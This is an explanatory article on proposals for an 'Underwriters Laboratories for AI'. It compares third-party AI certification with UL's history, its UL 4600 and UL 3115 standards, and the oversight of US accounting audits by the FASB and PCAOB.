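# An Underwriters Laboratories for AI: Risk Standards, AI RMF Profiles and Independent Auditors

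## The proposal and the roles it separates

"An Underwriters Laboratories for AI" is shorthand for a group of proposals under which outside bodies would check artificial intelligence systems against published safety standards and certify those that pass. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that property insurers founded in 1894, tests and certifies electrical goods. Many versions also borrow from company accounting, where independent auditors check a firm's books against rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body. For AI, the standard would set a limit on acceptable risk for a system whose failure or misuse could kill people, injure them or cause damage on a large scale. Someone other than the developer would then report whether the system stays within that limit.

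The case for such a scheme is that buyers and insurers lack the information to check AI systems themselves. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, or an insurer that covers the hospital, cannot inspect the training data or rerun the developer's tests. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that an evaluation needs data, logs and access to the model, most of which the developer holds. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, therefore largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns.

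The companies' internal checks also look limited, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks in which twelve developers set out how they will manage severe risks. Seven scored 0% on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings began almost immediately, and they object that the arrangement depends on the developers' goodwill.

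### From written standard to withdrawn certificate

In the proposal's simplest form, a standards body writes down what a safe system must do, an auditor gathers evidence on whether a particular system does it, and a certifier issues a certificate that others can rely on. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a tutoring program that an education-technology company builds on a frontier developer's model and sells to schools. Their own plan doesn't include a certificate, but the example can easily be extended to include one.

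In Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, lawmakers first decide whether the tutor needs an outside audit. They would weigh how severe and reversible the harm could be, how sensitive the data are, how much the system does on its own and how vulnerable its users are. The same model might need an audit when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. A standards body then writes the requirements. For a tutor, these might include a maximum rate of harmful answers to children on a fixed set of tests and a duty to keep records of complaints.

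A committee picks an auditor with proven competence in both AI and education, and the company has no say in the choice. Before testing starts, the auditor writes a plan that states the question, the version of the product, its intended use, the people it will affect, the methods and the evidence required. The model's developer holds some of that evidence, such as training data and earlier test results, while the company and the schools hold the rest, such as usage logs and complaints. If any of them withholds evidence, the auditor may report that the evidence was insufficient. Kalkar and colleagues treat that as a valid result, so that nobody can pass by withholding information.

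When the auditor finds a fault, the company can dispute it or repair it. After a repair, the auditor retests the tutor and checks that the repair broke nothing else. The certifier compares the final findings with the standard and, if they satisfy it, issues a certificate for that version of the tutor in that use. Parents and schools see a public statement of what the audit covered, its overall result and its limits.

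Once issued, the certificate can soon be out of date. Kalkar and colleagues say that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, and their proposal would require a new review whenever an updated model goes into the product. A tutor certified in September could be running on a different model before the winter holidays. Later inspections therefore have to follow incidents and version changes, because an annual visit would miss a good deal. If an inspector finds a serious fault that the company will not correct, or a change that it did not report, the certifier withdraws the certificate.

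The effect of withdrawing certification depends on whether the law requires it. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, a chapter of its 2024 report on AI accountability, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, compared voluntary certification, which helps buyers choose, with mandatory certification before release, which amounts to a licence. A tutor that loses a voluntary mark can stay on sale, though schools may stop buying it, while one that loses its licence must be withdrawn from sale. OpenAI told the agency that it supported licensing for the most capable future models. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, objected that mandatory certification would build a "regulatory moat" around large established companies. The NTIA considered it impractical to certify every AI system and wanted the benefits of proof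 before release weighed against the harm to new entrants.

### Five roles

The sequence calls for five roles. For US company accounts, existing bodies already fill nearly all of them, as the NTIA described in another chapter, *Financial Assurance* (2024). Besides the FASB, these bodies include the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002 to supervise auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the PCAOB.

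| Role | Task | US company accounts (NTIA) | AI audits, as Kalkar and colleagues would arrange them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setter | Writes the requirements | FASB for accounts, PCAOB for the conduct of audits | A standards-setting body |
| Auditor | Gathers evidence and reports whether a company or product meets the requirements | An independent accounting firm | A private verifier with official designation |
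| Certifier | Formally states that a company or product meets the standard | No separate body; the auditor attests to the accounts | None; regulators, courts, insurers and buyers receive the findings as evidence |
| Accreditor | Checks that auditors and certifiers are competent and impartial | PCAOB, which registers and inspects audit firms | A designation and oversight body |
| Government overseer | Supervises the private bodies and gives their work legal force | SEC | Legislators and regulators |

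The auditor inspects the tutor, and the accreditor inspects the auditor. Other industries have long worked this way. In Japan, according to *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), certification bodies audit companies against international standards, and a national accreditation body examines the certification bodies. UL's comments on AI standards to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described another layer, in which a government agency formally recognises the accreditor.

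Kalkar and colleagues think one or two bodies could not do all this work, even though so many bodies cost money and take years to build. They want those who set rules not to apply them, those who apply rules not to police themselves, and those who pay for an audit not to control it. An auditor that wrote its own standard could choose requirements that its clients already meet, and a certifier that accredited itself would answer to nobody after passing a dangerous product. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies for their ratings, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could take its securities to another.

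UL, however, combined three roles that the accounting system divides. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, describes how UL developed standards and also tested and certified products against them, and credits those standards with saving lives. Combining the roles is attractive for AI in practice, because a laboratory that finds new failures in its own tests can revise its standard without waiting for another organisation to act. The same paper holds that standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, will need updating far faster than traditional standards.

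Separating the roles on an organisation chart does not guarantee independent judgement either. There are few qualified evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues cite research from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, on how much these evaluators share professional circles and opinions about AI risk with the staff of the companies they examine. If the standard setter, the auditor and the accreditor all recruit from this group, all three could make the same mistake.

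### Company, model or product

An audit can examine a company's practices, a trained model or a finished product, and passing one of these audits does not mean passing the others. An auditor of practices checks whether the developer follows its own testing procedures, records incidents and gives somebody the authority to stop a release. A developer could do all of this and still release a model with a dangerous flaw. A model auditor runs the model on chosen tasks, for instance to find out whether it will help a user plan a cyberattack. These tests provide little evidence of how a tutor built on that model will treat a ten-year-old, because the tutor has its own instructions, filters and users. To certify the product, an auditor has to judge the whole service in a stated use.

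The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* explains that certification can in principle attach to any of these, and even to an organisation's personnel. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should cover only a defined service or decision process, never a developer, a model family or a brand. They complain that current American laws and bills concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risks, which leaves no one examining the more common harms of everyday use. That is a real gap, but lawmakers have a reason for their focus. A model that can help somebody build a biological weapon is dangerous in any product, and checking products one at a time would be a slow way to discover the danger.

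Product testing also has limits. In *What Does It Mean to Certify an AI Product as Safe?*, Kobielus listed hazards a laboratory could look for, such as a device that acts without its user's authority or fails badly in unfamiliar conditions. He said a laboratory could not detect other problems, including social bias, breakdowns among many interacting systems and any later decline in a product's accuracy.

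### The AI Risk Management Framework

American proposals often start from the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, and refers users to laws and regulations for guidance on that. The NTIA wrote in *Role of Standards* (2024) that when a standard offers ways to measure risk but no threshold, nobody can assume that a company which complies has managed its risks acceptably. An auditor could confirm that the tutoring company had followed the framework, and parents would still not know whether one harmful answer in a thousand was too many. NIST also encourages "profiles", versions of the framework for particular sectors or uses, which could include a threshold. Somebody would still have to choose the number, and the NTIA doubted that technical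 standards bodies were equipped to settle questions of value on their own.

### Where the comparison came from

UL was already inspecting AI and software products in 2018, according to BigDATAwire's *Underwriting AI Safety* (2018). Kobielus wrote his list in response to a news report about UL's interest in AI, and proposed that UL and similar laboratories around the world adopt such tests. His proposal is an early explicit version of the comparison with UL, but not necessarily the first, and the comparison has no single founding text.

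The comparison to accounting developed alongside the comparison to UL. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) drew on the PCAOB's record to argue that a board should monitor AI auditors and that a regulator or accreditor, rather than the audited company, should choose the auditor. The publisher Tim O'Reilly combined the two comparisons in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023). He called for an independent standards body like the FASB, regulators like the SEC to enforce its standards, and auditors to check companies' disclosures, and he added UL as a possible model for outside testing. His standards would begin with the measurements that developers already use to manage their own systems, much as accounting rules grew out of the bookkeeping of medieval merchants. That would make the rules practical but would also give the companies a large part in deciding what counts as a measurement.

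In September 2023 Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, presented a fuller version of the proposal to the US Senate in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Krishnan, 2023). He recommended that Congress require federal agencies to use the AI RMF and direct NIST to write standards for high-stakes fields. Auditors would apply those standards before a system went into use, and he compared their report to the work of an "underwriters lab". Two months later, in *Repurposing the Wheel*, Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) addressed the accreditor's role. They called for a study on how to designate accreditation bodies, so that different certifiers would judge AI systems consistently.

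By March 2024 the comparison was familiar enough for the NTIA to call financial assurance "an obvious referent" for AI. The ideas it drew from public comments included an audit oversight board like the PCAOB, but its own *Recommendations* (2024) were more cautious. The agency wanted guidelines for audits, certification of auditors and mandatory independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, and it thought certification before release deserved further consideration. It warned that the AI auditing business was still immature and that some requirements might have to wait, but it expected legal requirements to help the business mature.

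The proposals differ on how much to leave in private hands. Krishnan proposed that a government institute write the standards. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes another approach, in which the state sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations that compete to certify developers against them. Gillian Hadfield developed that idea as "regulatory markets", Dean Ball argued for a version of it, and the non-profit organisation Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. UL Solutions (2025), the company that gave the comparison its name, launched a safety certification service for AI-powered products in November 2025.

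## Underwriters Laboratories: from electrical fires to AI products

In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Columbian Exposition, a fair due to open in Chicago the next year. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, describes miles of untried electrical wiring running through buildings of plaster and jute. The Palace of Electricity worried the insurers most. Two of their associations in Chicago sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer and inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. Merrill had already urged his employers to set up a system for testing electrical equipment before it reached the public, but they had turned him down.

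In Chicago he followed the fire patrols around the site and reviewed the wiring and the exhibits. The insurers then wrote the policies, at least partly because of his inspections. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair ran "without a major electrical fire". However, the authorised history records that small electrical fires kept breaking out, and that twelve firemen died in a fire in the Cold Storage Building, most of them when a badly designed smokestack collapsed. Nobody can say how many fires the inspections prevented.

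Manufacturers Merrill had met at the fair began asking him how to confirm that their new products were safe. With money from fire insurers and some of the manufacturers, he opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a Chicago fire patrol station. He had two employees and $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes. On 24 March 1894 he tested an asbestos paper whose maker described it as fireproof and non-absorbent insulation. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof but rejected the rest of the description. He judged the product against its maker's claims because his bureau had not yet written a standard. Its first standard, on tin-clad fire doors, is now in its 21st edition, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *About Us*.

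### Why the mark counted

Merrill could not ban a dangerous lamp, but his reports mattered because insurers paid for fire damage and could refuse cover or charge more for it. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national body, soon began to fund the work, and in 1895 Merrill's small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. When he incorporated the bureau as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901, its Illinois charter allowed it to contract with manufacturers about recommending their appliances to insurance organisations. UL sent favourable results to the insurers who subscribed to its bulletins.

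Electrical and fire codes gave builders another reason to choose tested equipment. Merrill joined the National Fire Protection Association, which wrote UL's test data and conclusions into its codes over the following decades. In 1914 the association, the insurers' board and UL agreed in writing to keep cooperating on rules for installing devices that could cause or prevent fires. UL alone would decide whether the devices themselves were suitable.

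UL introduced its label in 1906. A manufacturer applied for a test and sent samples, and UL's engineers tried to reproduce the worst conditions the product might meet in use. They exposed roofing to flame and an artificial hurricane, and they heated safes and then dropped them. In 1916 the average test took a month. About half the products passed, and manufacturers paid either way. A council of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance underwriters, reviewed the engineers' findings and had authority to approve them.

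Laboratory tests cover only a few samples, and the goods a factory later sells to the public may differ from them. UL therefore gave each manufacturer and local inspector a handbook for checking the first lot of labelled goods, and inspectors kept visiting the factory after that. Engineers also retested appliances at least once a year. By the early 1920s UL was sending examiners from 68 cities to thousands of factories and issuing about fifty million labels a month, as many as it had issued in all of 1915.

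In 1917 UL separated from the insurers' board and came to depend on manufacturers' fees. An official of the board had worried that the insurers would be drawn into lawsuits over UL's findings, and Merrill wanted UL to be free of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda. *Engineering Progress* treats the change as a gain in credibility, because clients paid whether their products passed or failed. But UL's income now came from the companies it judged. The insurers kept a good deal of influence. They still sat on the councils, and a manager of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. This weakens UL as proof that a laboratory can take fees from manufacturers and stay honest, because people who had to pay for fire losses were watching over its findings.

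Federal recognition came much later. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, requires many kinds of equipment used at work to be approved by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory. UL is one of several private laboratories with that status. OSHA accredits the laboratories and examines individual sites. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Recognizes Norway Site for Product Safety Testing and Certification* (2026) describes a case in which OSHA staff reviewed a laboratory in person in 2025 and found that it did not meet some requirements. The agency recognised the site in October 2026, after the company had dealt with the problems.

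### Three organisations with the same initials

Merrill's laboratory has since become three organisations. Two are non-profits. UL Research Institutes studies hazards, and UL Standards & Engagement publishes standards. The third, UL Solutions, is a company that tests, inspects and certifies products for a fee, and it listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024 (UL Solutions, *Executive Leadership*). It has revenue of about $3 billion a year, and its mark goes on about 22 billion products annually (Brady, 2026, *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap*).

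The division separates the standard setter from the certifier, at least in principle. A manufacturer can buy a standard from the non-profit and have someone other than UL Solutions assess its product, or in some cases use its own staff. UL has two main documents on AI. The non-profit issued UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles and machines, through a committee that votes on the text. UL Solutions itself wrote UL 3115, which covers AI products in general.

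### UL 4600: the maker argues its own case

UL 4600 covers autonomous products that move without human supervision, such as self-driving cars, farm and mining vehicles and small drones. A laboratory can test a safe by dropping it from a fixed height and seeing whether it opens, but it cannot test a self-driving truck in every situation the truck will meet on the road. UL 4600 therefore requires the maker to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

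According to UL Standards & Engagement, such a case for a fleet of trucks has to answer thousands of questions, including what happens when there is mud on a sensor. The maker describes how the truck's perception, braking and steering would respond, and how quickly. It supplies evidence from tests, simulations or use on the road, and states what risk remains. The standard contains long lists of prompts so that the maker does not overlook an awkward topic. The maker must keep some records, including a log of hazards, but the text in the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) catalogue allows any reasonable method of finding the hazards. GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* reproduces the standard's caution that its requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient.

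UL states that UL 4600 neither defines pass/fail criteria for safety nor sets acceptable levels of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case therefore also decides what "safe" means in it. One truck maker could aim to match the crash rate of human drivers and another to halve it, and both could satisfy the standard if they argued their cases fully. The standard offers some protection against lenient definitions by strongly recommending that makers add up the risks from all hazards, rather than call each one small and ignore the total.

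The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill before Congress, would supply part of what is missing by requiring the maker of a self-driving truck to have a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one without automated driving. Lawmakers would then set the level of safety, and UL 4600 would provide a way to argue that a truck reaches it. AI proposals could use the same sensible division of labour. It is easier to apply to trucks, though, because they can be compared with the record of human drivers, and there is no equally obvious baseline for a general-purpose AI model.

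The independent assessment required by UL 4600 is less independent and less thorough than the term suggests. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported that a maker conforms by auditing itself and then obtaining an independent assessment, and that the assessor may be one of the maker's own employees. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the text, the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and its claims can be traced to evidence, while experts within the development team make the deeper technical assessment. The maker can keep the safety case private, and the assessor's report states how far the product conforms without revealing the argument. A company may hire an outside assessor and publish more. If it does only what the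 standard requires, however, residents of a town where its driverless trucks operate have to rely on a safety case they can't read and an assessor who may work for the company.

The standard is stronger on what happens after release. It requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. For example, if a safety case assumes a truck will detect a pedestrian at a certain distance, the maker could count how often the truck detects one too late and investigate if the count passes a set limit. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) found plenty of example indicators in the standard and the writing around it, but often no explanation of how each one makes the product safer. They proposed an argument template to fill this gap, along with further indicators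 to check that the first ones are working. Their design is early and comes without evidence that it reduces accidents, but it addresses the danger that a maker could collect reassuring numbers that have little to do with harm.

Nearly 40 voting members now work on UL 4600, including carmakers, insurers, researchers, consumer groups and government agencies. According to the unofficial guide, last updated in 2021, a new version was expected every year or two, with a transition period in which makers could still use the old one. A 2023 revision added guidance for autonomous trucks. Gatik, which delivers goods for Walmart and other large companies, bases its safety case on the standard.

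### UL 3115 and the first AI certificates

UL Solutions published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025, three days before it launched its AI certification service. The document is an "outline of investigation", the company's term for safety criteria it develops itself when a new technology has no established UL standard. Jennifer Scanlon, the chief executive, told Brady that the company's engineers and scientists first ask customers what worries them, then consider what else should worry them. For AI, they arrived at questions about bias, the accuracy of training data and who makes the final check on a system's output.

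The requirements apply to many kinds of AI products, in addition to any existing safety standard for the product. They cover how robust the system is, how its maker handles data and manages risk, how well users can understand its output and how people can oversee it. Makers must also document the system and manage changes over its life. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* presents UL 3115 as a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework guides an organisation, and UL 3115 applies the same ideas to a single product. The service page also contrasts UL 3115 with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

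In an earlier comment to NIST, UL argued that safety must be an explicit requirement for AI, because designers who aim only at "trustworthy" systems may neglect it. UL 3115 makes safety explicit, but the assessment also covers privacy, fairness and freedom from bias. One mark therefore covers things as different as the control of electrical equipment and the treatment of personal data, and a buyer cannot tell from the mark alone which of them the assessors examined closely.

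It is not entirely clear what the assessors do. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview from May, the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that it was delivering the services "entirely through document review", with no physical testing. Customers send in documents showing how they built their systems. But later in the interview he said that the company tests how a system responds under different conditions. The case studies of the first two certified products also describe more than document review.

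One of the two is a control component in a data-centre energy management system made by the clean-energy company Qcells. The system uses weather forecasts, electricity prices and expected demand to plan a data centre's energy use, and an operator approves each plan before any equipment acts on it. UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component* lists a document review, an audit of working practices, product demonstrations, tests the customer ran, and stress tests. Slone's remark is consistent with this list if UL's staff watched the customer run its tests and did no laboratory tests themselves, but UL Solutions has not described it that way. The AI service seems much gentler than the work of an early UL engineer, who described his testing method as "we give it hell".

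Omniconn Platform 4.0, from a company in the United Arab Emirates, was the first product to receive the certificate. It connects a building's heating and cooling, sensors and fire panels, and recommends adjustments, for example when the sunny side of an office block warms up faster than usual. Staff can approve, change or decline the recommendations. UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations* reports that the company had to put in writing who is responsible for decisions about AI risk, what the AI component cannot do and how operators learn of those limits.

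Both accounts are promotional, and neither gives an error rate. For the Qcells component, the assessors determined the intended behaviour from the system's documented design, the customer's own risk assessment and any applicable outside requirements. Much of the benchmark therefore came from the maker, as it does under UL 4600. Slone said that a certificate confirms only that one version of a product met the requirements for one use at one time, and that UL's role was not to declare AI safe in any broad sense.

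### Who wrote the rules, and who sells the advice

UL 3115 can be criticized because no consensus committee approved it. The voters on UL 4600 include consumer groups and insurers, who have reasons to resist a standard that suits manufacturers. UL Solutions wrote UL 3115 after talking to its customers, and it earns fees when they apply for certificates, so it has a reason to set requirements they can meet.

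The company's reply, given by Slone, is that it can update an outline quickly and that something like UL 3115 may eventually become a UL standard. UL Solutions also designed UL 3115 to check products against recognised international standards, which come from outside the company. Speed is a good reason to begin with an outline, because it would have been foolish to wait years for a committee to agree on a first draft. It is a weaker reason to leave consumers and insurers out once certificates are on sale, since the UL 4600 committee has revised its text without long fixed waits in between. UL Solutions could publish each new version at once and have an outside panel review it within months.

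The other objection is that UL Solutions sells advice alongside certification. Its services include training, help with adopting AI responsibly and checks of customers' marketing claims about their AI. A firm that has advised a company on its AI controls may find it awkward to fail them afterwards. The early laboratory took pride in not acting as consulting engineer for products that had failed, leaving manufacturers to read the safety standard and work out the repair themselves.

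UL Solutions has answered a similar concern about medical devices. In a notice on its website, the company says it has processes for managing conflicts of interest and will not provide consultancy to customers for whom it carries out certain official device assessments. The notice makes no such promise to buyers of certified AI. Extending the ban to AI would be simple, but the company would lose some advisory work.

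### How far the electrical comparison holds

Electrical faults are physical, so a wire that overheats under a given load will overheat under the same load anywhere. An engineer can repeat the test, find the point of failure and write a limit into a standard. An AI model, however, may answer the same question differently each time, and a dangerous answer may be so rare that a short test misses it.

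Software is easier to certify than a lamp in one respect, because every copy of a given version is the same and nobody needs to visit a factory to check that later copies match the sample. But, as with the certified school tutor, the version soon changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, that findings lapse automatically when those conditions change, and that automated checks monitor the parts that change fastest. A UL Solutions employee was among the paper's many authors. Slone also calls for continued monitoring and recertification. UL's factory visits addressed much the same problem, but those inspectors were checking that a product had stayed the same, whereas an AI inspector has to judge a product that its maker intends to change.

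The range of uses is harder to deal with. A safety case depends on a stated use and environment. UL's engineers could list most of what might happen to an electric iron, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot cannot list what its users will ask for. The first UL 3115 certificates avoid the problem because both products do a limited job and let an operator reject a recommendation. This approach could work for a hospital's scheduling tool or a factory robot, but it would leave the underlying model largely unexamined. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer can cause harm with a model it uses only internally, and a product laboratory would not be called on to examine such a model.

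UL has some experience with deliberate misuse. By 1923 it had a council on burglary protection, which dealt with people trying to defeat the product. UL 4600 also covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks on sensors, though it leaves most of the detail of information security to other standards. But a burglar has to be physically present and start again with each safe, while someone who finds a way around an AI model's safeguards can publish it, and thousands of people can use it that day. Unlike a safe, the model may also help them attack something else.

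The asbestos paper that UL tested in 1894 is a warning that a certificate covers only the hazards tested. UL's later work, with that of other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos did resist fire, as the tests had shown, but it also killed people who inhaled its dust. The engineers had tested for fire, which was the insurers' concern, and had no test for the danger of the dust. AI assessors are in a worse position, because developers keep adding abilities to their models, and each one may bring a hazard that last year's standard did not cover.

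Finally, fire insurers had losses to study and a direct interest in reducing them. AI losses are harder to see because most of the cover for AI agents is in policies written for other risks, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Insurers have also begun to exclude such losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. Fire insurers also faced many claims at once after the great Chicago fire of 1871, but a faulty model can cause losses around the world rather than in a single city.

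## Accounting standards and the inspection of auditors

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish audited accounts, whereas buyers could usually choose a lamp without a UL label. Congress imposed the audit requirement after the stock market crash of 1929. An auditor can refuse to approve accounts that break the rules. The SEC does not normally accept accounts without that approval, so a company that refuses to correct them risks being delisted from the stock exchange.

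The SEC has the legal power to write accounting rules but leaves most of that work to the FASB. A company uses the FASB's rules to decide when it may count a sale as revenue. Its auditor, a private firm, follows the PCAOB's rules when gathering evidence that the sale took place. The four largest audit firms, known as the Big Four, are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

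### How a private body gets to write the rules

The SEC has treated the FASB's standards as authoritative since 1973. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 added a legal test, which the SEC (2003) applied when it recognised the FASB again the following year. The standard setter must be a private organisation whose trustees serve the public interest. Most of the trustees must have no tie to an accounting firm while in office or in the two years before. The organisation must draw on the fees that the Act provides for and be able to change its rules promptly by majority vote. It must also keep the rules up to date and consider whether moving them closer to international ones would benefit investors. The SEC must judge that the organisation can make financial reporting more accurate and protect investors better.

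Recognition leaves the SEC with a good deal of control. It can still write its own rules or recognise a second standard setter. It expects to hear about proposed appointments in time to comment, and it refers urgent problems to the FASB. It said in 2003 that it had rarely rejected a FASB standard.

Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power, so that the agency would judge the standard setter without writing every test itself. UL Solutions, which wrote UL 3115 and sells certificates based on it, would probably fail an AI version of the rule on trustees. However, that rule covers only ties to accounting firms. It would not stop the companies that publish accounts from filling most of the trustee seats, and the equivalent companies in AI would be the developers.

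The Financial Accounting Foundation, which oversees the FASB, used to raise money from donors. Since 2002, listed companies have had to pay a fee based on their market value, so no company can threaten to stop paying because it dislikes a proposed rule. According to CFO Dive (2026), 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million in 2024, or less than $5,000 each on average. Fees for 2026 total about $29 million, which covers only part of the FASB's $55.3 million budget. The foundation also sells subscriptions and publications. The SEC Historical Society notes that the change made the FASB more independent of companies and auditors but raised a new concern about government influence, because the SEC reviews the fee.

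The FASB's seven members work full time. Finalists for a post may have to list everything they own and sell any holdings that could create a conflict, including shares in individual companies, according to Lugo's *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress*. The chair serves a single seven-year term, while other members serve five years and can be reappointed once. These rules address financial conflicts, but they can't remove the habits members bring from their profession. The current chair spent more than 30 years at EY, and his successor, Hillary Salo, is a former KPMG partner, according to *Financial Accounting Foundation Names Next Chair of FASB* (2026). An AI standards board would face the same difficulty if it recruited from AI developers.

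### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had reported large profits by immediately counting the expected future gains from long-term contracts as income. It had also moved debts into separate partnerships that did not appear in its main accounts. Under the rules of the time, a company could leave such a partnership out if, among other conditions, outside investors put up at least 3% of its capital. Enron designed partnerships to meet that minimum, but in at least one important case it fell short. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it removed more than half a billion dollars of past profit.

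A risk threshold for AI could have the same flaw as the 3% test. The test was easy to check, but it did not measure who would bear the losses if a partnership failed, which is what investors needed to know. In 2003 the FASB replaced it with rules that required a closer look at who carried the risk.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of five giant accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's panel of accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods. The partners in charge of the account overrode him, and the firm took him off Enron matters after the client complained. Once the SEC began asking questions, Andersen's staff shredded documents on a large scale. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies.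 The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

Large accounting firms reviewed one another's work, but these reviews had not caught the problem. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review just as Enron was collapsing. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the PCAOB and allowed only two of its five members to be current or former certified public accountants. Congress could instead have kept a regulator run by the industry, like the one for stockbrokers that is now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

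The Act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over to another partner after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, now hires the auditor and sets its pay. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts. Managers must also assess the company's internal controls, which are the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud. At larger companies, the auditor gives its own opinion on these controls.

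Congress still let companies pay for their own audits, although researchers have since tried other arrangements elsewhere. The ban on consulting was a firmer response to conflicts of interest than anything UL Solutions has promised its AI customers. The fall of Andersen left only four firms large enough to audit the biggest companies, and a regulator would now hesitate to close one of them. AI auditing could easily reach the same position because there are so few qualified evaluators.

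### What inspectors look for

The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. In the inspection described in its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors reviewed 64 audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. They picked 48 because the risk of error looked high and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. The inspectors then read the parts of each audit that seemed most likely to contain mistakes.

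Newspapers report the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Deloitte had such deficiencies in three of its 64 inspected audits. In one, for a consumer goods company, Deloitte did not test any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue. It also tested too small a sample of another unit's revenue.

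A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. The inspectors found no incorrect opinions among the Deloitte audits they reviewed, but they often cannot tell whether accounts are correct, because they see only the auditor's files and the company's public statements and have no direct access to its managers or books. An AI accreditor with the same powers could learn that an auditor had run too few tests, but not whether the model was dangerous.

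The PCAOB publishes these findings for each firm without naming the audited companies. It keeps criticism of a firm's general quality controls private unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it also prevents clients and investors from learning about weaknesses for a year.

In the latest overall results, inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits and found 23% deficient, down from 38% the year before (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) put the share for 2023 at nearly half. Deficiency rates at the six largest American firms have fallen steeply (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

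| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspectors favor audits that are more likely to have problems, so these rates don't represent all audits. The mix of audits also changes from year to year, and the PCAOB warns against simple comparisons over time or between firms. Even so, BDO's 86% is remarkably high for a licensed firm working under detailed rules. It came more than twenty years after Congress set up an inspector, so outside inspection can expose bad audits for a long time before it fixes them.

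### Better audits or softer inspections

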